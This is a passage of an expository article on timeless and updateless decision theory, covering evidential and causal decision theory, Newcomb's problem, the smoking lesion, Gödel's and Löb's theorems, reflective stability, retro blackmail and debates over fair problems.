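# Timeless and updateless decision theory: how they work, their models in logic, and how they differ from evidential decision theory

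## The two older decision rules and the logic needed

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two closely related accounts of how a rational agent should choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out TDT in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The computer engineer Wei Dai had proposed UDT in 2009. Both theories treat a decision as the output of a computation. The same computation, or another that must give the same answer, may run in more than one place, such as in a twin or in the head of someone predicting the agent's choice. An agent who follows TDT chooses as if fixing that output everywhere at once. An agent who follows UDT chooses a policy (a complete mapping from possible observations to actions) using the beliefs it held before observing anything. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares,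 2017) later presented the same family of ideas under the name functional decision theory (FDT).

Timeless decision theory and updateless decision theory (UDT) are alternatives to two older rules, evidential and causal decision theory. Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s about cases in which the older two recommend different choices. The most exact versions of UDT are programs that search for mathematical proofs. Theorems that Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb proved about arithmetic help determine what these programs can and cannot do.

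### Expected utility and the two rules

Decision theorists use a number, called utility, to measure how much an agent wants an outcome. Few options lead to one outcome for certain, so they evaluate an option by its expected utility, which is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which a holiday in Amsterdam has utility 0 for you and a holiday in Cardiff has utility 1. A lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam then has expected utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If you are indifferent between the ticket and a certain trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok also has utility 3/4 for you.

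A lottery ticket has fixed chances, but in most decisions the chances depend on what you do. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have more fun without studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not she studies. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't, and her utilities are 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

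So the sum needs the probability of each outcome *given* the act. The two older rules differ over what "given" means.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability:

EDT: value of an act = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Here Σ means a sum over all outcomes, U is utility, and P(outcome | act) is the probability of the outcome and the act together, divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is already certain not to perform the act, the divisor is zero and the act's value is undefined. An agent who follows EDT supposes that she has just learned she will perform the act, and asks how good that news is. Yudkowsky's English version of the rule is to take the actions you would be glad to hear you had taken.

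Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the same sum but uses a different kind of supposition. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the difference with an example from the Second World War. If we suppose that Germany *did* have nuclear weapons in 1944, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped Hitler from using them, since we know he never did. If we ask instead what *would have* happened if Germany had got nuclear weapons in 1944, the answer is that he would probably have used them. In the first case, we add a fact to our beliefs and adjust the rest to fit. In the second, which is the kind CDT uses, we keep history the same up to the relevant moment, make the smallest change that brings the event about, and work out what would happen from there.

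CDT needs the second kind of supposition. A common way to write it borrows the "do" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

CDT: value of an act = Σ P(outcome | do(act)) × U(outcome)

The "do" stands for an intervention. The agent imagines setting the act directly, cut off from its usual causes, and considers only its effects. An act set this way carries no information about its causes, so the agent's beliefs about the past don't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several other ways to state the rule, including David Lewis's, which averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts. These versions agree on the cases that matter here.

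Studying is a sign of passing because it helps cause passing, so EDT and CDT agree about the student too. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not help cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take only the opaque box or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that you would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that you would take both. Nothing you do now can change what is in the box.

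| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be the same as dollars, and let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice you make. For an agent who follows EDT, the choice is evidence about the forecast, and the two sums are

One box: *p* × 1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000 + *p* × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × *p*

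Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × *p* is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when *p* is greater than 0.5005. So the EDT agent is indifferent if the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, and she takes one box if it is more accurate than that. The threshold is so close to 50% because the money that depends on the prediction is a thousand times the money in the transparent box. At 99% accuracy, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

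For an agent who follows CDT, *p* does not enter the calculation. Let *q* be her probability that the opaque box is full. Setting her act by hand does not change the contents, so *q* is the same whether she takes one box or both. One box is worth 1,000,000 × *q*, and both are worth 1,000,000 × *q* + 1,000. She takes both because doing so is better by exactly $1,000 whatever *q* is. Making the predictor infallible does not change this calculation, and defenders of CDT accept that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel's argument that even with a certain prediction, the agent would still have done better with both boxes.

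Each side finds its own answer obvious. Two-boxers ask you to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. She would advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, and since you already know this, they argue, you should take both. One-boxers point out that the aim is to get money, and that nearly everyone who took one box went home with a million while nearly everyone who took two went home with a thousand. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the two-boxers' reply: people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying a more expensive ticket will not make you rich. On this view, one-boxers got their millions because the opaque boxes they were offered were already full when they chose. After more than fifty years, philosophers have reached no consensus.

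### The smoking lesion

A second case seems to count against EDT. An agent is deciding whether to smoke, which she would enjoy. In her world smoking does no harm, but a lesion she cannot detect makes people fond of smoking and tends to give them a fatal cancer, so smokers die of the cancer far more often than other people. She cares much more about avoiding the cancer than about the pleasure of smoking.

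An agent who follows EDT is usually thought to refrain from smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, though some defenders of EDT dispute this verdict. An agent who follows CDT smokes, because refraining would not remove the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares take the problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. This kind of case is also called Solomon's problem, after a version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper about King Solomon and another man's wife. Yudkowsky replaces the cigarettes with chewing gum, because smoking really does cause cancer and readers find that hard to ignore.

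On paper, the lesion problem looks much like Newcomb's problem. In both, the large stake depends on something already settled, and the agent controls only a small, sure gain. EDT forgoes that gain in both problems, while CDT takes it.

### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds that such a system is formal only if there is a mechanical way to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier sentences, and the last sentence is the theorem.

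Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms lay down how "the next number", addition and multiplication behave. It also has a principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every number has it. (Strictly this is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but a machine can still recognise any member of the family.)

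A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound, because it may prove a false sentence without also proving its negation. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound.

### Why a false "if" makes a conditional true

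In these systems, "if A, then B" is what logicians call the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. So whenever A is false, the conditional is true, whether or not B is true.

Ordinary mathematics relies on this, though it looks perverse. Every number divisible by 4 is even, so "if *n* is divisible by 4, then *n* is even" ought to hold for every *n*. When *n* is 6, the "if" part is false and the "then" part is true, and when *n* is 7, both parts are false. If either instance counted as false, the general law would be false too.

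Proofs behave accordingly. Once a system has proved "not A", it can prove "if A, then B" for any B you like. (Hence the damage a single contradiction does. A system that proves "not A" gets "if A, then B" for free, and if it also proves A, it can detach B, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language.)

Suppose a program in fact outputs 1. Then "if the program outputs 2, its owner receives a million dollars" and "if the program outputs 2, its owner receives nothing" are both true material conditionals. Neither is a guide to what would have happened if the program had output 2, which is what someone choosing the output would want to know. The CDT formula uses a counterfactual "if", which concerns how things would go if the act were different. A program that weighs its options by proving material conditionals has only the material "if", and several of the later failures of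 proof-based UDT come from this.

### How arithmetic can describe programs and proofs

PA can express statements only about numbers, so to express a statement about a program, we encode the program as a number, using a method due to Gödel. Programs, sentences and proofs are all strings of symbols. A fixed scheme turns each string into a number, called its Gödel number, much as a computer stores text as numbers.

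Under such a scheme, "program M halts with output S after *t* steps" becomes a claim about three numbers, which anyone can check mechanically by running M for *t* steps. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows that every relation that can be computed in this way has an arithmetical formula that PA proves for the numbers that stand in the relation and refutes for those that don't. So if a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does. If a program runs forever, PA may not be able to prove it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) goes further and treats its agents as formulas of arithmetic, with Gödel numbers for source code.

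Checking a proof is one more mechanical task. PA therefore has a formula for "*x* is the code of a proof of the sentence with code *y*", and putting "there is an *x* such that" in front gives a formula for "the sentence with code *y* is provable in PA". Logicians abbreviate this with a box: □A is the arithmetical sentence which expresses that PA proves A. The box obeys some simple laws:

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A. (Given a proof, PA can verify it.)
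- PA proves that if □(if A, then B) and □A, then □B. (Joining two proofs end to end gives a third.)
- PA proves that if □A, then □□A. (PA can carry out the argument for the first law itself.)

None of these lets PA infer A from □A. That inference amounts to trusting PA's own proofs, and it is the subject of Löb's theorem.

The diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves D equivalent to "D has this property". In programming, the same technique is called quining. A program can contain a recipe for reproducing its own source code and then compute with that code as with any other data. It can therefore search for proofs about what it will output.

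### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic has sentences in its language that it neither proves nor disproves. (J. Barkley Rosser later improved the theorem so that it requires only consistency.) The proof for PA applies the diagonal lemma to unprovability to obtain a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "PA does not prove G". If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, by the first law of the box. But □G is equivalent to "not G", so PA would contradict itself. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. If PA is sound, it does not prove "not G" either, because "not G" is false.

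The theorem concerns one system at a time. A different system can prove G, trivially if it has G as an axiom, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading the theorem as showing that there are truths nobody can ever prove.

According to the second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind with slightly more arithmetic can prove its own consistency. For PA, the sentence "not □(0 = 1)" expresses consistency. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that PA fails to prove even one sentence would also prove that PA is consistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove of *any* sentence that PA fails to prove it. This limit matters a good deal for programs that search for proofs about themselves.

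The theorem also shows that adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA produces a system that is consistent but unsound. If the new system were contradictory, PA would refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out.

### Löb's theorem

People who trust PA believe, of any sentence A, that if PA proves A then A is true. One might hope that PA could at least prove this for sentences taken one at a time. In 1955 Löb showed when it can:

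Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if □A, then A", then PA proves A.

Yudkowsky (2020), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, illustrates it with the conditional "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". This should be true, since PA surely doesn't prove that 1 + 2 = 5, and a conditional is true when its "if" part is false. But if PA could prove this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 1 + 2 = 5. PA also proves that 1 + 2 is not 5, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove even that a proof of 1 + 2 = 5 would be reliable. PA can prove the matching conditional for 2 + 2 = 4, because it proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and a conditional follows from its "then" part. In general, PA can prove such a conditional for exactly those sentences that it proves anyway.

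The proof of the theorem resembles an old joke proof that Santa Claus exists, which starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Löb's version replaces "true" with "provable". Suppose PA proves "if □A, then A". By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if □L, then A". Now assume □L inside PA. Then PA proves L, and so proves "if □L, then A". By the third law of the box it also proves □L, so it proves A. This gives □A, and the original supposition then gives A. PA has therefore derived A from the assumption □L, so it proves "if □L, then A". That sentence is equivalent to L, so PA also proves L. By the first law it then proves □L, and A follows.

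Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence H equivalent to "PA proves H". PA proves "if □H, then H" directly from the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem it proves H. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces an introduction to the subject by Patrick LaVictoire, who says that a theorem from 1955 turns up in research on decision-making because this sort of self-reference arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. The theorem's effect on an agent that chooses by searching for proofs is sometimes helpful and sometimes disastrous.

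Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's. If PA proved "not □(0 = 1)", it would also prove "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", because a material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 0 = 1.

Someone who is confident that PA is consistent can add its consistency as a new axiom. Barasz and colleagues call the result PA+1. It proves things about PA that PA cannot, for example that certain sentences have no proof in PA. It does not prove its own consistency, which takes PA+2, and so on without end.

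## Why a new decision rule was sought

### Nozick's question

When Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, he compared it with cases like the smoking lesion and asked what the difference was. In one of these cases, a man is choosing between becoming an academic and becoming a professional athlete, and somewhat prefers the academic career. He doesn't know which of two men is his father. One had a fatal hereditary disease and, separately, a heritable tendency towards an intellectual life, and the other had neither. Becoming an academic would therefore be evidence that the first man is his father and that he has inherited the disease. Nozick thought it absurd to become an athlete for that reason, since the man either has the disease already or doesn't. But the million dollars is also already either in the box or not, and many people who agree with Nozick about the athlete still feel drawn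 to leave the $1,000 behind.

Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent, to be consistent, must side with CDT in both problems or with EDT in both. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that neither pair of choices earns the most. When the small gain is $1,000 and the large one $1,000,000 in both problems, the agent who does best on average takes one box and smokes. She could do this by following EDT in the first problem and CDT in the second, but she would still need a way to tell when to follow each. Yudkowsky wanted a single rule that gives both answers.

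To argue that the two problems really differ, he starts with what a CDT agent would want in advance. Suppose somebody offers her two binding commitments. The first will make her take a single box in Newcomb's problem, and it takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast. Since the commitment helps to cause the forecast, she should count its effect on the money by her own rule. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the commitment raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so she accepts it. The second will stop her from smoking. She turns it down because she would lose a pleasure worth $1,000 without affecting the lesion or her chance of cancer.

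So a CDT agent treats the two problems differently if someone asks her early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to the fact that a reliable predictor accurately models how the agent reasons, while a lesion doesn't.

Causal decision theorists can accept the argument about commitments without taking one box. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent should commit herself to taking one box if she gets the chance before the prediction. But he says that once she has committed, she is only carrying out a plan when the boxes arrive, and that someone who is still deciding should take both. Yudkowsky wanted something stronger, a rule by which an agent takes one box through ordinary deliberation, with no commitment in place.

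### Playing against a copy

The case for such a rule is easiest to see when the predictor is a duplicate of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. Here the players are identical deterministic programs, and each knows that the other is identical. The agent cares only about her own payoff:

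| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A CDT agent notes that her act has no effect on the copy's. Let *p* be her probability that the copy cooperates, which she holds fixed while she compares her options:

Cooperate: 2 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p*

Defect: 3 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so she defects. The copy runs the same calculation and defects too, and each gets 1. If the calculation had favored cooperating, each would have got 2. The CDT agent's comparison relies on the payoffs of 3 and 0, which were never available because two identical deterministic programs with the same input can't give different outputs.

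This is a version of Newcomb's problem, as David Lewis showed in 1979 for the prisoner's dilemma between people who think alike. In the table, the agent gets 2 if the copy cooperates, plus 1 if she defects. In Newcomb's problem, she gets $1,000,000 if the forecast was that she would take one box, plus $1,000 if she takes both.

The case doesn't depend on a perfect copy either. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches your choice 90% of the time. If that rate holds whichever choice you make, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The two are equal at a match rate of 75%, well above the 50.05% of Newcomb's problem, because the sure gain from defecting is half as large as the gain from the opponent's cooperation. A causal theorist won't accept these calculations, since they make the probability of the opponent's choice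 depend on an act that doesn't cause it. Lewis, Gibbard and Harper all thought it rational to defect even against a perfect copy.

Soares and Fallenstein grant that the causal calculation correctly answers a slightly different question. If a programmer can alter one of the two programs after the copying and before the game, she should make it defect, because the other program will stay as it is. If she is writing a program that will play against its own copy, she should make it cooperate. They think an agent deliberating inside the game is in the second situation, because its copy will reach the same conclusion it does.

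### Stability under reflection

An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure can ask which procedure to have. A decision theory is stable under reflection if an agent who follows it would choose to keep it. Philosophers also call such a theory "self-recommending". In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) defines a theory as self-recommending if using it to decide which theory to follow permits choosing that same theory, and he argues that failing this test counts against a theory. He targets alternatives to expected utility theory, but the test applies equally to CDT.

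CDT can recommend its own replacement, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a prisoner's dilemma between copies of a CDT agent. At time 1 the agent can rewrite herself, at time 2 someone copies her, at time 3 each copy can rewrite itself, and at time 4 the copies play. At time 1 she can still affect both players, because the copying will duplicate whatever code is there. She expects a payoff of 2 if she turns herself into a cooperator and 1 if she doesn't, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

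Suppose she misses the chance. At time 3 she cannot causally affect the other copy's code, so making only herself a cooperator looks like giving up 1 for nothing. She leaves her code alone, and so does the copy. Her preferences and the game are the same as at time 1, but she now calculates effects from a later moment.

The instability matters because CDT agents would not find the better theory by rewriting themselves, so philosophers still need to look for it. An agent who rewrites herself at noon on Tuesday can affect predictions that depend on how she is after noon, but not predictions based on an earlier scan. So her new procedure takes one box if the predictor scanned her on Tuesday afternoon and both boxes if the scan was on Monday, even if the two scans are equally accurate.

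A defender of CDT might instead blame the agent's inability to commit herself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory this way in 2004. In their best-known case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. Eve gets utility equal to the size of each piece she eats, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, as she knew from the start she would. If she could commit herself to stopping after some finite number of pieces, she would avoid expulsion. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve reasons correctly and merely lacks a useful ability.

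Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, extracts from their defence the general principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it occurs only for agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that we should reject this principle. But anyone who accepts it can answer the timeline above by pointing out that the agent lost because she missed her chance to bind herself at time 1.

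### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which an agent refuses a chance to bind herself. They build it from a simpler case, in which a rich artificial agent trades on the stock market. A researcher who is known for honesty and can predict the agent perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. The virus lies dormant for a day after release, and only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. The researcher doesn't want to lose $150 million, and so releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

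Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not do so if the agent were certain to refuse. A commitment to refuse would solve the problem as described so far, and a CDT agent would make one if it knew that someone was about to steal its code.

In the retro blackmail problem, the researcher already has the agent's original source code. The agent knows this, and it can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this opportunity too, and so must work out from the original code whether the agent will use it. Call the rewrite that would make the agent refuse to pay "the patch". Let *q* be the agent's probability that the agent in the researcher's prediction installs the patch, in which case there will be no virus. The real agent's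 choice has no causal influence on that prediction, so a CDT agent treats *q* as fixed and compares its expected losses:

Install the patch: (1 − *q*) × $150 million

Don't install it: (1 − *q*) × $100 million

Unless *q* is exactly 1, the patch looks like a bad idea to the agent, because it seems only to make the agent refuse when paying would be cheaper. So the agent doesn't adopt the patch, the researcher predicts this, and the agent loses $100 million. If *q* is 0, the patch appears to cost $50 million, and Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent would then pay $49 million to avoid it.

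The reasoning to be formalized treats the real agent's choice and the predicted agent's choice as one, because both agents run the same code on the same question and so reach the same conclusion. If that conclusion is to install the patch, the researcher stays away and the loss is zero; otherwise, the loss is $100 million.

A CDT agent would decline the patch even before the researcher got hold of the code, because the researcher will predict from the *original* code, and the agent can never affect what that code was. The defence that the agent merely lacks the power to commit therefore doesn't cover this case. A causal theorist has to say instead that the agent is right to refuse the patch and is simply unlucky to face such an enemy. That position is consistent, but it is hard to combine with the hope that an agent who starts with CDT will repair the theory.

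Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT has a similar instability, which they illustrate with a separate blackmail case. They conclude that a better theory needs two changes: the agent must choose whole policies instead of single acts, and it must treat its decision as settling its algorithm's output everywhere. The first change alone defeats the ordinary blackmailer, but not the one with the old source code. It also leads UDT to some verdicts that are much less appealing than refusing blackmail, such as paying in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money because a coin has already landed the wrong way.

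### Winning

The standard used so far, how much a decision rule's followers earn, needs some limits, because for any rule one can invent a problem in which it does well. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of taking whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers do very well if a mind-reader pays each of them a million dollars and punishes everyone else.

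They therefore compare rules only on what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem, not on how she arrives at her decision. A predictor who scans your brain and fines you for believing in CDT is unfair. Newcomb's predictor is fair, they say, because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reason for taking it. They report that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival rule.

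Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that the definition of a fair problem isn't finished. Someone could keep a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, and punish whoever does the same thing as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet Fiona always loses, and followers of other rules may not. The game seems rigged against her, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know a principled, general way to rule out such games or convert them into equivalent ones for other agents.

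The older objection is that payoffs don't measure rationality. Gibbard and Harper concluded that if someone good at predicting behaviour rewards irrational people, irrational people will get rich. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) is named after the taunt that one-boxers aim at two-boxers. Lewis gives the two-boxers' usual answer, that there was no million to be had when they came to choose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

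Lewis wanted both sides to accept at least that a predictor *can* reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, but he couldn't establish even this. Suppose the predictor announces that the million will now go to people who make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. Once an agent believes that a certain choice brings the million, making it is excellent news, so EDT counts it as rational, which contradicts the announcement. The choice an evidential theorist considers rational therefore never loses in a way that she could foresee. She may go on treating riches as a sign of rationality while a causal theorist goes on denying it, a situation Lewis called a standoff.

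Some causal theorists prefer to keep a link between rationality and money but change what they compare. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Over many rounds, Erica averages $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe complains that they haven't had the same opportunities, since Erica finds a full box nine times in ten and she finds one only once in ten. Taking one box in Chloe's rounds would average $100,000, or $1,000 less than Chloe gets, while taking both in Erica's would average $901,000, or $1,000 more than Erica gets. By this standard, rationality depends on how much wealth people create from the options they face rather than how much they end up with.

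Chloe soon has to revise the standard. In another game, a predictor who is right 80% of the time guesses which of two doors the player will choose and puts $100 behind the other. Whichever door Chloe favours, she averages $20 in rounds where the other door would have averaged $80, so both choices are wrong by her formula. Exchanging rounds in the original game is also odd, because if a one-boxer plays Chloe's rounds, nine boxes in ten are empty, and the predictor must be wrong about the one-boxer nine times in ten. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about CDT in general. They object that the agent weighs her options by imagining that a predictor she knows to be reliable fails just when she makes this decision.

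Their reply to Gibbard and Harper is that "this problem rewards irrationality" is a good explanation only when we have other grounds for calling the choice irrational. We have such grounds against alphabetical decision theory, which gives bad advice nearly everywhere, and they think the smoking lesion provides them against EDT too. But nobody has shown such grounds against a new rule that takes one box and also smokes, and we can't just assume that taking one box is irrational, because that is the point in dispute. This argument seems right, but it shows only that Gibbard and Harper's explanation doesn't refute the new rule. It leaves open whether getting rich is evidence in the rule's favour.

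Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that it is clear who gets richer. He had refereed a version of the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, and the post includes parts of his report. He says much depends on whether you count everyone or only those who face the choice. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens damage worth $1,000,000, and she sends letters only to people she predicts will pay. Suppose she mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. People who would pay always get a letter and lose $1,000, while people who would refuse lose $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. But among people who get a letter, refusers lose $1,000,000 and payers lose $1,000. Schwarz thinks it insane not to pay once you have the letter, since you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral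 premises.

Schwarz also thinks that this reading of "fair" is tailored to FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz describes a variant called Newcomb's Revenge, with the same two boxes, in which the predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if she expects you to take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone agrees that the right choice in the variant is to take both boxes. People disposed to take one box in the original problem then leave with $1,000, and people disposed to take two leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this any less fair than the original.

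Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded problems that punish an agent for what she would do in some *other* problem, arguing that no decision theory is safe from them. The exclusion isn't arbitrary, because Newcomb's Revenge, unlike the original problem, has no act that gets you the million if you are the sort of person who would do it there. A reader of Schwarz's post added that in everyday life people often trust us because they predict we won't abuse their trust, while demons who punish the trustworthy are rare. Schwarz replied that this matters less because real people care about integrity, reputation and each other as well as money.

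His other counterexample is harder to exclude as unfair. You are wondering whether to have children, and you are sure that they would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. If FDT recommended not having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so FDT tells you to have them, and you are miserable. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives here than followers of CDT. It isn't obvious how a definition of fairness could exclude this problem on the ground that your existence depends on your father's choice in his own problem, and not on yours, while still allowing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. There too, the agent's payoff depends on what somebody else does, and the argument for cooperating counts the copy's choice together with her own.

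Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT, but he would rather change what agents want than their decision rule. If a player in the prisoner's dilemma above cares about the copy's payoff as much as her own, she values the total payoff, which is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating is then better by 1 whatever the copy does, so a CDT agent cooperates. Likewise, an agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

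A later essay on the forum LessWrong, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, offers a compromise. It keeps the new theories' recommendations but bases them on something like cooperation with one's past self, which the essay treats as outside decision theory. This might make the recommendations easier to accept, but it gives up the original aim of saying what it is rational to choose.

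### Forerunners

Others had similar ideas before Yudkowsky and Dai. In columns for *Scientific American* in 1983, Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same answer, and should therefore cooperate. He called this superrationality. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe in which an exact duplicate of you does whatever you do. To kill a bird in the duplicate's half of the universe, you need only throw a stone the right way in yours. He called this relation "quasi-causation" and thought it as good as causation for ensuring that something happens. In a 2006 book, Gary Drescher defended taking one box on the grounds that an agent can sensibly act for the sake of something her act doesn't cause.

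Others came to similar conclusions by thinking about plans and dispositions. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement*, and again in 1994, that a rational person should assess her policies as a whole and then act on the best one. Meacham proposed a "cohesive" decision theory, in which the agent follows the plan that looks best given her initial beliefs. Schwarz groups Meacham's theory with FDT and Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory.

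TDT may be closest to the work of the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who argued that causal decision theorists should take one box by their own principles. Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn and Yudkowsky with independently finding that an agent comparing her options should imagine different outputs of her decision algorithm, not just different movements of her body.

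## Timeless decision theory: choosing the output of a computation

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky summarized TDT as the instruction to choose as though you control the output of the computation you implement, including the output of every other copy and simulation of it.

To let an agent calculate this, he changed what goes into Pearl's causal diagrams, the source of the "do" in the CDT formula.

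### Causal diagrams and the Markov condition

A causal diagram has a node for each thing that can vary and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In Yudkowsky's first example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The probability of a full set of outcomes is the product of the probabilities of each outcome given its direct causes. Suppose it is summer with probability 25%, a summer day has no rain with probability 80%, and the sprinkler is on in summer with probability 30%. With the sprinkler on and no rain, the sidewalk is wet with probability 99%, and a wet sidewalk is slippery with probability 80%. The probability of all five outcomes is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 4.8%.

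The diagram has no arrow from the season to slipperiness, so it implies that once you know how wet the sidewalk is, learning the season tells you nothing more about how slippery it is. Statisticians say that wetness "screens off" the season from slipperiness. To predict what happens if you pour water on the sidewalk yourself, you cut the arrows into the wetness node, set it to "wet", and recompute only the nodes downstream of it. The sidewalk becomes more slippery, but rain is no more likely than before. If you had merely noticed that the sidewalk was wet, you would have raised your probability of rain.

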